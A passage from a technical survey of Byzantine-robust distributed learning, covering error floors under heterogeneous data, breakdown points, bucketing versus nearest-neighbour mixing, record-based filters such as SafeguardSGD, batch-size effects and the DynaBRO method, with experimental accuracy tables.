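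The CIFAR-10 runs did not separate the two causes either. Ruan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 50,000 rounds with batches of 4 and $\alpha=0.5$, and tuned the momentum between 0.5 and 0.9. Momentum improved the results in every scenario, but again a gap remained.

They also varied $B^2$ directly on a one-dimensional problem with 20 honest workers and a rule that makes the largest permitted error. The final error rose with $B^2$, and a larger $\kappa$ narrowed the range of $B^2$ that training could tolerate. Since they built the rule to make this error, the test confirms the formula but provides little evidence about medians or Krum.

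### Gradients that agree at the optimum

The ten-worker example works because the tenth worker's gradient is far from zero at the joint minimum. If every honest gradient were zero there, an attacker who kept sending a large gradient near the end of training would stand out.

A model may have enough parameters to fit all the training data at once, in which case it is called *overparameterized*. Every honest worker's loss then reaches its minimum at the same parameter values, and $(G,B)$-dissimilarity can hold with $G=0$. As training proceeds, the honest gradients shrink together, and so do the differences between them that attackers can exploit.

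Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their Theorem IV that if $G=0$ and $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, worker momentum with a robust aggregator has no error floor and converges at a rate of the same order as with identical data. Because the aggregator must adapt as the spread shrinks, they require it to work without $\rho$ as an input.

The condition on $B^2$ is strict. The smallest constant their proof gives for the geometric median with bucketing is $c=16$. With 10% Byzantine workers, $B^2$ must then be below about 0.01, so the honest gradients may typically differ from their average by no more than a tenth of its length. They remark that a smaller $B^2$ is always possible within a limited region by accepting a larger $\zeta^2$, but a positive $\zeta^2$ restores the floor.

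In an experiment on MNIST with Byzantine workers present, networks with wider layers had smaller estimated values of $B^2$ during training and lower training losses. This supports the mechanism but does not establish that large networks in general meet the theorem's threshold.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that sufficient overparameterization is common in practice. This is plausible for an image classifier that trains until it labels nearly every training image correctly, but much less so when honest workers' data pair the same input with different outputs. If one phone's owner usually follows "see you" with "tomorrow" and another's with "soon", no keyboard model, however large, can predict both perfectly from those two words. The probabilities that best fit one phone's data differ from those that best fit the other's, so $G$ stays above zero.

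Even where the assumption holds, it protects only the average loss across honest workers. An overparameterized model usually has many ways to fit the honest data, and attackers may be able to steer training toward one that misbehaves on inputs no honest worker holds. Karimireddy and colleagues study overall accuracy, not these backdoor attacks.

### The largest tolerable fraction of attackers

A common minimum does not guarantee convergence if too few honest workers have losses that identify it. Suppose there are ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Two workers hold the loss $2(x-a)^2$, two hold $2(x+a)^2$, and the other six have a loss of zero everywhere, which any model minimizes.

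If the two workers whose losses are minimized at $-a$ are Byzantine, the average honest loss is $\frac12(x-a)^2$. Every honest gradient is zero at $x=a$, so $G=0$. If the two workers whose losses are minimized at $a$ are Byzantine instead, the minimum of the average honest loss is at $-a$. The server cannot distinguish these cases, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can guarantee any finite error.

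The average honest gradient in the first case is $x-a$. Two honest gradients exceed it by $3(x-a)$ and six fall short of it by $x-a$, which gives $B^2=(2\times9+6\times1)/8=3$. More generally, if $\delta n$ honest workers supply the whole gradient, then $B^2=(1-2\delta)/\delta$. Solving for $\delta$ gives the breakdown point

$$\delta=\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

Gaucher and colleagues credit this limit to Allouah and colleagues. It is the familiar 50% for $B=0$, 20% for $B^2=3$, and 10% for $B^2=8$. In plain terms, $\delta n$ attackers can contradict any information that only $\delta n$ honest workers have in their data.

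Existing rules do not reach this limit. With exact gradients and a strongly convex average loss, the guarantee for gradient descent requires $\kappa B^2<1$. The table shows this condition for 10% Byzantine workers. Gaucher and colleagues propose the Huber-type rule, which is related to centered clipping and has coefficient $2\delta/(1-3\delta)$.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | Guarantee holds for $B^2$ below |
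|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.125 | 8 |
| Huber-type rule | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Geometric and coordinate-wise median | 5.06 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 6.75 | 0.15 |

In practice, the size of $B^2$ depends on the task. If the average loss is $\mu$-strongly convex and every worker's loss is convex and $L$-smooth, $B^2$ can be as large as $2(L/\mu-1)$. For $L/\mu=100$, this maximum is 198, and the tolerable fraction of Byzantine workers falls to one in 200. This worst case occurs when a few workers supply nearly all the curvature in some direction. Workers with broadly similar data would have a much smaller $B^2$, but the server cannot measure it reliably because any measurement would include reports from the Byzantine workers.

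### Redundancy among the workers' losses

The example with the million fails because the six indifferent workers cannot settle the dispute. In *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2020), Nirupam Gupta and Nitin Vaidya identified the missing condition. With $f=\delta n$ Byzantine workers, the losses are *$2f$-redundant* if every group of $n-2f$ honest workers has the same joint minimum as all the honest workers together. Gupta and Vaidya proved that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee finding the exact honest minimum if and only if the losses are $2f$-redundant.

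An example shows why redundancy is enough. Suppose ten workers each measure one point on an unknown straight line, and one of them is Byzantine. The nine honest workers measure different points exactly, but none could find the line alone. The server looks for nine workers such that every eight of them determine the same line. The nine honest workers pass this test, so the search succeeds. Any nine workers that pass include at least eight honest ones, and those eight determine the true line.

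Such a search takes a lot of computation. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, the server would have to examine the same 53,130 groups of 20 as in minimum-diameter averaging and, within each, compare the minima of 15,504 groups of 15. The condition describes when the exact answer is available in principle, but practical algorithms need further assumptions to find it by gradient steps.

Redundancy occurs naturally when many sensors observe the same thing, and an operator can create it by giving the same data to several workers. That works in a company's own data centre but defeats the purpose of federated learning. Measurement errors also break the exact redundancy condition, since a line fitted to eight noisy points differs slightly from one fitted to nine. The server can then be expected to find only an approximate answer, whose accuracy depends on how far apart the different groups' minima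 are.

### Faster convergence to the same floor

When the data have no such structure, an algorithm can still reach the floor sooner. Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of the robust rule as an inexact gradient with a squared error of at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, so they can reuse existing theory that doesn't involve attackers. For strongly convex losses and exact gradients, ordinary gradient descent approaches its floor of $\kappa G^2/(\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$ exponentially, needing a number of rounds proportional to $L/\mu$.

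Accelerated methods, which also use the direction of earlier steps, need a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$. For $L/\mu=100$, that is about 10 rounds instead of 100 for the same relative improvement, ignoring constants. In many earlier analyses, this speed came with a floor $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ times higher. Gaucher and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided the higher floor for Byzantine training, but only with $B=0$. The accelerated method of Gaucher and colleagues keeps the lower floor for positive $B$ as well.

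The accelerated method tolerates a smaller fraction of Byzantine workers than gradient descent does. It requires $\kappa B^2$ to be at most of order $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, while gradient descent only requires it to be below 1. In the worst case for $B^2$, and with a rule whose $\kappa$ is close to the minimum, gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine fraction of order $\mu/L$ and the accelerated method one of order $(\mu/L)^{3/2}$. For $L/\mu=100$, these are about one worker in a hundred and one in a thousand. Earlier accelerated methods that allowed a positive $B$ required a fraction below about one in ten thousand under the same assumptions.

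## Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The error floors for differing data grow with the aggregation rule's coefficient $\kappa$. For Krum and both medians, $\kappa$ stays at 1/3 or more even with one Byzantine worker among a thousand. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing fix this. In both, the server averages some of the messages with one another and then applies its usual rule to the averages.

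### Errors without attackers

Krum and the medians return a typical value, which can be far from the average. Suppose all 25 workers are honest, and 13 send 1 while 12 send −1. The average is 0.04, but Krum and both medians return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues gave a similar example in 2021, in which every worker sends 1 or −1 at random. With an odd number of workers, however large, these rules always return 1 or −1, although the expected value is 0.

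If the values come from random mini-batches, the majority changes from round to round and the errors partly cancel, unless the noise is skewed. For the density $3/x^4$ from the earlier example, the median of many messages is about 0.24 below the mean in every round. Larger batches reduce this error because averages over many samples are less skewed.

Larger batches do not help if the workers hold different data. If the same 13 workers send 1 in every round because of their data, the median is always 1, and the other 12 workers never influence the model.

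### The mimic attack

Attackers can create such an imbalance by copying. In the *mimic attack*, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced with bucketing, all the Byzantine workers pick the same honest worker and send whatever it sends. Suppose 10 honest workers send 1, another 10 send −1, and 5 attackers copy one of the first group. The server receives 15 ones and 10 minus ones. The honest average is 0 and the plain average of all 25 values is 0.2, but the median is 1 in every round.

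The server cannot reject the copied message as implausible, because an honest worker sent it. It could discard exact duplicates, but the attackers could add a little noise to each copy. In the published implementation, the attackers take about one pass over the data to find the direction in which the honest messages vary most. They then copy the worker whose message lies furthest in that direction. When all workers draw from the same data, the attack has little effect, because it only gives extra weight to one worker's random noise.

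### How bucketing works

Bucketing shuffles the messages in each round and averages them in groups of $s$, though the last group may be smaller. The server then applies its usual aggregation rule to the $\lceil n/s\rceil$ averages.

(The printed algorithm divides every group's sum by $s$, which would shrink the average of a smaller last group. The proof divides by the group's actual size.)

In the mimic example, a pair averages to 1, 0 or −1, and many pairs average to 0 because they contain a 1 and a −1. The median of the 13 group averages is 0 in about 98% of rounds and 1 in the rest. Its average error over many rounds is therefore about 0.02, a tenth of the plain average's error.

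Lemma 1 of the bucketing paper describes the gain and its price. If two honest messages have an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$, then the averages of two full groups of honest messages satisfy

$$\mathbb E\|y_i-y_j\|^2\le\frac{\rho^2}{s}.$$

But a single Byzantine message spoils its whole group, so the fraction of spoiled groups can be as high as $s\delta$. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, pairs give 13 groups, of which up to 5 are spoiled. Groups of three give only 9, so 5 spoiled groups would be a majority. This happens in 36% of rounds, when the 5 attackers all land in different groups.

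Theorem I uses the lemma to bound the rule's expected squared error. If $\delta_{\max}$ is the fraction of spoiled groups that the rule can tolerate and $s=\lfloor\delta_{\max}/\delta\rfloor$, the error is of order $\delta\rho^2$ for Krum, with $\delta_{\max}$ below 1/4, and for the geometric median, with $\delta_{\max}$ below 1/2. The coordinate-wise median also tolerates up to half, but its bound is larger by a factor of $d$, the number of model parameters.

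For example, with 1% Byzantine workers and groups of 25, at most a quarter of the groups contain a Byzantine worker. The theorem then bounds the geometric median's squared error by $0.16\rho^2$. Without bucketing, the coefficient Allouah and colleagues proved for the geometric median gives a bound of about $2\rho^2$.

Two restrictions in Theorem I come from the proofs. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that the factor $d$ was due to the way they measured spread, and Allouah and colleagues later proved a coefficient for the coordinate-wise median that does not depend on $d$. Their results also cover a slightly modified Krum for any Byzantine minority. The limit of 1/4 came from correcting a mistake in Krum's original analysis, which treated the chosen message as if the server had picked it in advance. Krum's choice depends on the messages, so the one it picks can be unusually far from the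 average.

### Choosing the group size

Larger groups help only while the attackers remain well short of a majority. The next table combines Lemma 1 with the coefficient of Allouah and colleagues for the geometric median. It gives a rough upper bound on the squared error as a multiple of the variance of the honest messages, assuming that the attackers spoil as many groups as they can. (It ignores the small difference between the average of the unspoiled groups and the honest average.)

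| Group size $s$ | 5% Byzantine | 20% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bucketing) | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.8 | no guarantee |
| 8 | 4.5 | no guarantee |

With 5% Byzantine workers, groups of four are best among these sizes. With 20%, even groups of two weaken the worst-case bound. Such groups can still help against particular attacks, including mimic, in which Byzantine workers send messages no more extreme than honest ones.

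### The MNIST experiments

In experiments published in 2022, Karimireddy and colleagues used MNIST to test both the failure that occurs without attackers and the mimic attack. They sorted the images by digit and divided them among the honest workers, so most of these workers saw only one or two digits. None of these runs used momentum.

The test without attackers used 24 workers, according to the appendix, though the main text gives 20. Each class had about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit was 500 times as frequent as the rarest. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognised only the three most common digits could reach about 87% accuracy. The mimic test used balanced classes, 20 honest workers and 5 attackers.

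The table gives test accuracy in percent when workers hold different data, averaged over three runs. Bucketing uses pairs.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
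| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Even without attackers, the models trained with the two medians learned only two or three digits, despite accuracies of 80% and 83%. When every worker had the same mix of digits, all the rules reached at least 97.7% without attackers and at least 90.4% under the mimic attack, so the failures come from the differences between workers' data.

Bucketing recovered most of the loss for the geometric median, but Krum still did much worse. Krum returns the average of a single group, and two workers who each hold one or two digits cannot represent all ten. The plain average did at least as well as nearly every alternative in these two tests because neither contains an extreme message, so a server that expected only such attacks would not need a robust rule.

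Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded how often Krum chose each of 20 workers, a few of which were label-flipping attackers. Without bucketing, Krum chose an attacker almost every time, probably because each attacker held the whole dataset, which made the attackers' messages more alike than those of honest workers with different digits. With buckets of two or three, Krum's choices were spread much more evenly across the workers.

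In a broader test with 5 attackers among 25 workers and five kinds of attack, bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack. Momentum alone did not stop the two time-coupled attacks when workers held different data, but combining it with bucketing worked better. In a test of centered clipping with 53 workers under inner-product manipulation, larger groups sped up training, but pairs were usually enough. Pairs still worked when nearly 25% of the workers were Byzantine, about the point where attackers can corrupt half of the pairs.

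### What bucketing leaves unchanged

Bucketing on raw gradients is memoryless and invariant in distribution, so the impossibility theorem still applies to it. In the 300-worker example with 36 attackers, four is the largest group size that ensures only a minority of groups contain an attacker. The rare gradients, which average six per round, affect at most a handful of the 75 groups, so the median still returns the ordinary gradient. Training therefore leads to 0 in both problems, and the excess loss in the all-honest problem is still 0.01.

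Bucketing also cannot get below the heterogeneity limit, which applies to every algorithm. In the ten-worker example, pairing puts the unusual tenth worker in one of five groups, and the median ignores that group, so the model again goes to 0 whether the tenth worker is honest or Byzantine. Bucketing helps honest workers whose differences balance out when averaged, but it does not help a single worker with rare data.

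Bucketing improves the accuracy of the rule in a single round. Momentum removes the noise term from the bound with or without bucketing, but with the bare geometric median the remaining floor is of order $\zeta^2$ even if $\delta$ is tiny. Bucketing lowers this floor to order $\delta\zeta^2$, the best possible order. Variance reduction needs a similarly accurate rule.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

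Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with groups of similar messages. For each message $x_i$, the server finds the $n-\delta n$ messages nearest to it, including $x_i$ itself, and averages them:

$$y_i=\frac1{n-\delta n}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. It then applies its usual rule to the $n$ mixed messages $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

In the earlier example, the honest messages are 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the Byzantine message is 100. Mixing replaces each message with the average of its four nearest neighbours, counting itself. The four honest messages all become 3.25, and 100 becomes 28. Krum and both medians then return 3.25, the honest average. A subtler attacker would send 0. Then 0, 1, 2 and 3 all become 1.5, and 7 becomes 3.25. The median is now 1.5, which is further from the honest average than the unmixed median of 2.

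The guarantee holds for any rule that is $(f,\kappa)$-robust. After mixing, its coefficient is at most

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}(\kappa+1).$$

To see why, let $S$ be the set of honest workers and take one of them, $i$. Its neighbourhood $N_i$ has the same size as $S$, and at most $\delta n$ members of each set are missing from the other. The difference between $y_i$ and the honest average $\bar x_S$ therefore involves at most $2\delta n$ messages. Any Byzantine messages in $N_i$ must also be close to $x_i$, or honest ones would have taken their places. Together these facts give

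$$\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_j-x_i\|^2 .$$

Averaging over all honest $i$ doubles the factor, because the mean squared distance between two honest messages is twice their variance. So both the spread of the honest workers' mixed messages and the shift in their average are at most of order $\delta$ times the original variance. The usual rule then adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times the remaining spread, which gives the factor $\kappa+1$.

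The table applies the formula to the coefficients proved for the standard rules.

| Rule | $\delta=0.01$, alone | $\delta=0.01$, after mixing | $\delta=0.2$, alone | $\delta=0.2$, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric and coordinate-wise median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 7.11 | 16.2 |
| Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 8.00 | 18.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.67 | 7.3 |

As with bucketing, the proven benefit of mixing depends on having few attackers. For the medians, mixing improves the bound only when fewer than about 9% of workers are Byzantine. It never improves the trimmed mean's bound by an order of magnitude, because that rule's $\kappa$ is already proportional to $\delta$. Allouah and colleagues nevertheless found that mixing made the trimmed mean much more accurate in practice, and they suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this.

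Nearest-neighbour mixing is also memoryless, and reordering the input messages only reorders the mixed messages. An algorithm that mixes raw gradients and then applies a symmetric rule is therefore permutation-invariant, so mixing needs momentum or variance reduction, just as bucketing does.

### Two objections to bucketing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread of the honest messages only on average over the random orders. In an unlucky round, similar messages end up in the same groups and the spread barely falls. This randomness remains even if every worker computes its exact gradient. With nearest-neighbour mixing and exact gradients, gradient descent is certain to reach a squared gradient norm of order $\delta\zeta^2$.

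Their other objection is experimental. They trained a network on MNIST with momentum of 0.9 and 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, whose data differed greatly from worker to worker. They let the attackers tune the strength of the two time-coupled attacks. The table shows the percent accuracy with the geometric median, averaged over five runs. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

| Attack | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
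|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 92.0 | 39.8 | 81.3 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 65.6 | 44.7 | 75.3 |
| Label-flipping | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Sign-flipping | 57.9 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| Mimic | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |

With the geometric median, bucketing was best under three attacks but lowered accuracy by 52 points under "A Little Is Enough". With Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, mixing was best under all five attacks. Each of these three rules had a lowest accuracy across the attacks of between 70% and 79% with mixing, and between 36% and 43% with bucketing.

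On CIFAR-10, with 2 attackers among 17 workers, the tuned "A Little Is Enough" attack kept the bucketed coordinate-wise median at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The bucketed geometric median barely reached 30%, even when the workers' data were fairly similar. Nearest-neighbour mixing did far better in both cases. Under label-flipping, bucketing and mixing both trained well, though mixing was faster.

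The MNIST figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in 800 rounds, so they would not show a later collapse. Some also varied by more than 15 points between runs. Even so, differences of 30 points or more under the tuned attacks are hard to attribute to chance.

### The case for bucketing

The randomness is a smaller problem than the first objection may suggest. Whatever the order, $\delta n$ attackers can spoil at most $\delta n$ groups, so the server can prevent a spoiled majority by choosing a small enough $s$. If the server draws the order after the messages arrive, the attackers cannot adapt to it. With stochastic gradients, the guarantee for mixing also holds only on average, although mixing does not add randomness through grouping.

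The experiments tested bucketing close to its limit. On MNIST, the bucketed median and trimmed mean had identical results, as expected when 17 workers form 9 groups and the server trims 4 values at each end, leaving only the median. In that setup, attackers could spoil 4 of the 9 groups, and did so in about two thirds of rounds. A test with one or two attackers among a hundred workers would be closer to the case for which the theory recommends large groups.

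Grouping messages at random can also work better than grouping similar ones. In the mimic example with 15 ones and 10 minus ones, nearest-neighbour mixing turns each 1 into 0.5 and each −1 into 0. The median is then 0.5 in every round, while the median with random buckets is 0 in 98% of rounds. Mixing brings each message closer to the honest average but can preserve the majority that the attackers created.

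Bucketing also takes much less computation. Mixing compares every pair of messages, so its computation grows with $dn^2$, like Krum's. The server must compute 300 distances with 25 workers and 499,500 with 1,000, each between vectors with one entry per model parameter. Approximate search could reduce this. Bucketing needs only a few additions per coordinate and leaves fewer messages for the next step. After pairing 25 messages, Krum computes 78 distances instead of 300.

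Bucketing could also work with secure aggregation, which hides individual messages, because the server needs only the sum for each group. A Byzantine worker could corrupt its group's sum, but the analysis already counts that group as spoiled. Small groups would give less privacy, and nearest-neighbour mixing would not work without access to individual messages.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) still used pairs, combined with a geometric median, in its main experiments. Under inner-product manipulation, accuracy fell from 83.9% with 5 attackers among 25 workers to 69.1% with 8. Eight attackers contaminate a majority of the 13 groups in about 70% of rounds, so no theorem for the geometric median applies. Accuracy probably fell no further because the attack was mild. With 8 attackers but more similar data across workers, accuracy was between 87% and 90%.

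## Other assumptions that restore convergence

Bucketing and mixing make a single round more accurate, but attackers can still push in the same direction every round. Worker momentum and variance reduction can stop them, and so can a server that excludes workers with a suspicious record, asks for larger batches, or checks messages against outside information. Larger batches can help even when different workers are Byzantine at different times.

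### Excluding workers by their record

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed a filter for convex losses when all honest workers draw from the same data. The server keeps two running sums for each worker $i$:

$$B_i=\sum_{s\le t}g_{i,s},\qquad A_i=\sum_{s\le t}\langle g_{i,s},\,x_{s-1}-x_0\rangle .$$

$B_i$ adds up the worker's gradients, and $A_i$ measures how far they pointed in the direction the model had already moved. Honest workers' sums differ only because of noise. If the noise in each gradient has norm at most $V$, then with high probability the total noise over $t$ rounds has norm at most $2V\sqrt{tC}$, where $C=\ln(16nT/p)$ and $p$ is the permitted probability of failure. A constant bias adds up in proportion to $t$ instead of $\sqrt t$, so its total eventually exceeds this bound.

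In each round, the server does the following:

1. It finds a typical value of each sum. For $A$ this is the median. For $B$ it is any worker's sum that lies within $4V\sqrt{TC}$ of more than half of the workers' sums.
2. It permanently excludes any worker whose $B_i$ is more than $4V\sqrt{TC}$ from the typical value, or whose $A_i$ is more than $4DV\sqrt{TC}$ from it, where $D$ limits how far the model may move from its starting point.
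3. It also excludes any worker whose latest gradient is more than $4V$ from a typical one.
4. It averages the remaining gradients and updates the model.

The server needs both sums because of how errors harm a convex problem. If $e_s$ is a Byzantine worker's error in round $s$, the harm it does depends on

$$\sum_s\langle e_s,x_{s-1}-x^\star\rangle=\sum_s\langle e_s,x_{s-1}-x_0\rangle+\Big\langle\sum_s e_s,\;x_0-x^\star\Big\rangle .$$

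The check on $A_i$ limits the first term and the check on $B_i$ limits the second. With only the check on $B_i$, an attacker could push the model left when it was left of its starting point and right when it was to the right. These pushes could cancel in $B_i$, but they would all have the same sign in $A_i$.

Each Byzantine worker can therefore do harm of order $DV\sqrt T$ before the server excludes it. Dividing by $n$ workers and $T$ rounds, $\delta n$ such workers add about $\delta DV/\sqrt T$ to the excess loss. Ignoring logarithms, the full bound is of order

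$$\frac{LD^2}{T}+\frac{DV}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{\delta DV}{\sqrt T},$$

which has no floor. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the last term by more than a logarithmic factor.

The filter can be slow to exclude attackers. In the 300-worker example, the 36 attackers share the forging equally, so each drifts away from the honest workers by only 1.18 per round, but the server must allow for honest noise of up to $V=6.93$. With $p=0.01$, the thresholds never exclude these attackers in a run shorter than about 12,500 rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the server excludes them after about 122,000 rounds. Until then, it averages their gradients with the others.

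### Bounded noise and honest workers

With the right $V$, the server keeps every honest worker with probability at least $1-p$. If $V$ is too small, the filter can exclude most of them. Suppose the server in the all-honest version of the 300-worker example sets $V=1$, the standard deviation of the noise. A rare gradient lies 7.07 from an ordinary one, so any worker that sends a rare gradient fails the check on its latest gradient. Each worker has a 2% chance of this per round, so after 35 rounds the server has excluded about half of them. The remaining workers have sent only ordinary gradients, and their average leads to 0 instead of 0.141, as the median does.

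Karimireddy and colleagues object that a strict bound on the noise rules out even Gaussian noise, and that permanently excluding suspected workers is risky. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) partly answers the first objection, though heavy-tailed noise remains a problem. According to the paper, its analysis of a similar filter also works for noise whose length has Gaussian-like tails, with additional logarithmic factors.

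The stronger assumption can also reduce the number of rounds needed to reach a given gradient norm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is proportional to $V^2(\delta^2+1/n)$ for the filter of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and to $\sigma^2(\delta+1/n)$ for worker momentum. With 300 workers and $\delta=0.12$, the filter needs about one-seventh as many rounds as worker momentum if $V=\sigma$, but about seven times as many if $V=6.93\sigma$, as in the example.

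### A filter for neural networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried the convex filter on a neural network and found a simple attack that defeated it. Depending on the run, the server excluded most of the honest workers, training diverged, or the final model performed very poorly.

Their own method, SafeguardSGD, drops $A_i$ and sums each worker's gradients over two windows of different lengths, resetting the sums at the end of each window. It excludes workers whose sums are too far from a typical one. Within a short window, the gradient changes roughly in proportion to how far the model has moved, and that movement includes the accumulated errors of earlier rounds. Limiting the accumulated error therefore also limits the harm it can do. The longer window helps prove that the model leaves *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The 2021 guarantee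 for worker momentum covers only convergence to stationary points, which include saddle points.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy. The table compares the filter with the geometric median and with Zeno, which scores messages using data held by the server. In the last two attacks, designed against the filter, Byzantine workers send a negative gradient scaled by 0.6 or 0.7.

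| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 91.8 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Sign-flipping | 92.1 | 59.7 | 22.4 |
| Label-flipping | 92.4 | 83.1 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Negative gradient × 0.6 | 89.3 | 23.1 | 74.5 |
| Negative gradient × 0.7 | 92.1 | 20.0 | 33.4 |

The server caught no attackers when they flipped labels or sent old gradients, but accuracy did not suffer. It also caught none under the attack scaled by 0.6, and accuracy fell by about two points. The comparison did not include worker momentum. Choosing the thresholds required a trial run on a worker known to be honest, which a real server may not have.

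SafeguardSGD applies a gradient before checking it, which is probably why it could not recover when workers suddenly sent enormous vectors in the 2021 test. The convex filter checks the latest gradient before applying it, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention that SafeguardSGD could do the same.

In the ten-worker example, either filter would eventually exclude the unusual tenth worker even if it were honest.

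### Larger batches

With batches of $b$ samples, the noise floor for permutation-invariant algorithms is $\delta\sigma^2/(96b\mu)$. To guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$, workers need batches of at least

$$b\ge\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{96\mu\varepsilon}.$$

For $\delta=0.12$, $\sigma=\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, each batch needs at least 125 samples, and a particular aggregation rule may need more. The floor disappears only if the batches keep growing as the target gets smaller, or if the workers compute full gradients.

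Estimates of how many gradients this takes differ widely. For convex losses, Alistarh and colleagues calculate that reaching an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ takes batches of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in each of at least $\varepsilon^{-1}$ rounds. Reducing the error tenfold then requires a thousand times as many gradients, compared with a hundred times for their filter. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* gives a larger estimate, with batches of order $T$ in each of $T$ rounds. Each worker then computes about $T^2$ gradients, compared with only $T$ for worker momentum. This comparison assumes the same number of rounds for both methods, but training with such accurate gradients should take fewer.

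For smooth losses and a small squared gradient, large batches compare much better. Two lemmas in the same paper together give the bound

$$\frac{2L(f(x_0)-f^\star)}{T}+\frac{2\sigma^2(\kappa+1/n)}{b}$$

for raw gradients, an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule and a step size of $1/L$. Take 25 workers, $\delta=0.2$, the trimmed mean, and set $L$, $\sigma$ and the initial excess loss to 1. To bring the bound down to 0.01, it is enough to run 400 rounds with batches of about 1,080. For 0.001, both numbers grow tenfold, so the total number of gradients grows a hundredfold. Worker momentum has the same growth but spreads the gradients over many more rounds. Large batches can therefore save communication without a worse order of computation.

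Worker momentum can also be combined with larger batches. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied worker momentum with a fixed total number of gradients. The leading term of their bound does not depend on the batch size. Larger batches reduce one of the smaller terms, because there is less noise to conceal an attack, and increase another, because the model gets fewer updates. The best batch size grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers and with the cube root of the total number of gradients.

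They tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using eight workers, a momentum of 0.9 and the attack from "A Little Is Enough". The table shows the final accuracy in percent with the coordinate-wise median.

| Batch per worker | No attackers | 1 of 8 Byzantine | 3 of 8 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 33.1 |
| 128 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 66.4 |
| 512 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 83.3 |
| 1,024 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 80.9 |

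With three attackers, batches of 512 raised accuracy by 50 points for the same number of gradients. With centered clipping and no attackers, they also cut training time from 2,007 to 315 seconds. But under inner-product manipulation with three attackers, larger batches lowered accuracy with the median from 84.0% to 79.2%. Yang and colleagues got 84.7% by also normalizing the length of each update.

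### Byzantine workers that change over time

Filters and worker momentum both need the set of Byzantine workers to stay the same. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* describes an attack on momentum in which three workers take turns being Byzantine, each for $1/(3\alpha)$ rounds at a time, where $\alpha=1-\beta$.

For $\beta=0.99$, a turn lasts about 33 rounds. In the first round of a worker's turn, the attacker adds a large vector to its gradient, which brings the bias of its running average to a chosen vector $v$. He then adds $v$ in each remaining round to keep the bias there. The bias fades once the worker is honest again, but about 51% of it is left after the other two workers' turns. In the first round of the worker's next turn, the attacker therefore needs to add only $49v$ to restore the full bias.

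After the first cycle, all three averages stay biased by at least $0.48v$ in the same direction. No aggregation rule can remove this bias, and the attacker can make $v$ as large as he likes. In the usual theory, $\alpha$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, so the whole attack takes only about $3\sqrt T$ switches.

SafeguardSGD can tolerate some switching if it readmits all workers at the end of each long window. In the CIFAR-10 test, a version that did this every six passes over the data still performed well under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The guarantee covers switches between windows but not within them.

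### Large batches only when needed

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* proposes a method, DynaBRO, that needs no memory of earlier rounds. It gives the server an estimate with the low bias of a huge batch, although most rounds use small ones. Each round works as follows:

1. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on.
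2. Each worker sends averages of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ gradients.
3. The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately, which gives $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$.
4. If $2^J\le T$, it updates the model with
$$\hat g^0+2^J(\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}).$$
Otherwise it uses $\hat g^0$ alone.

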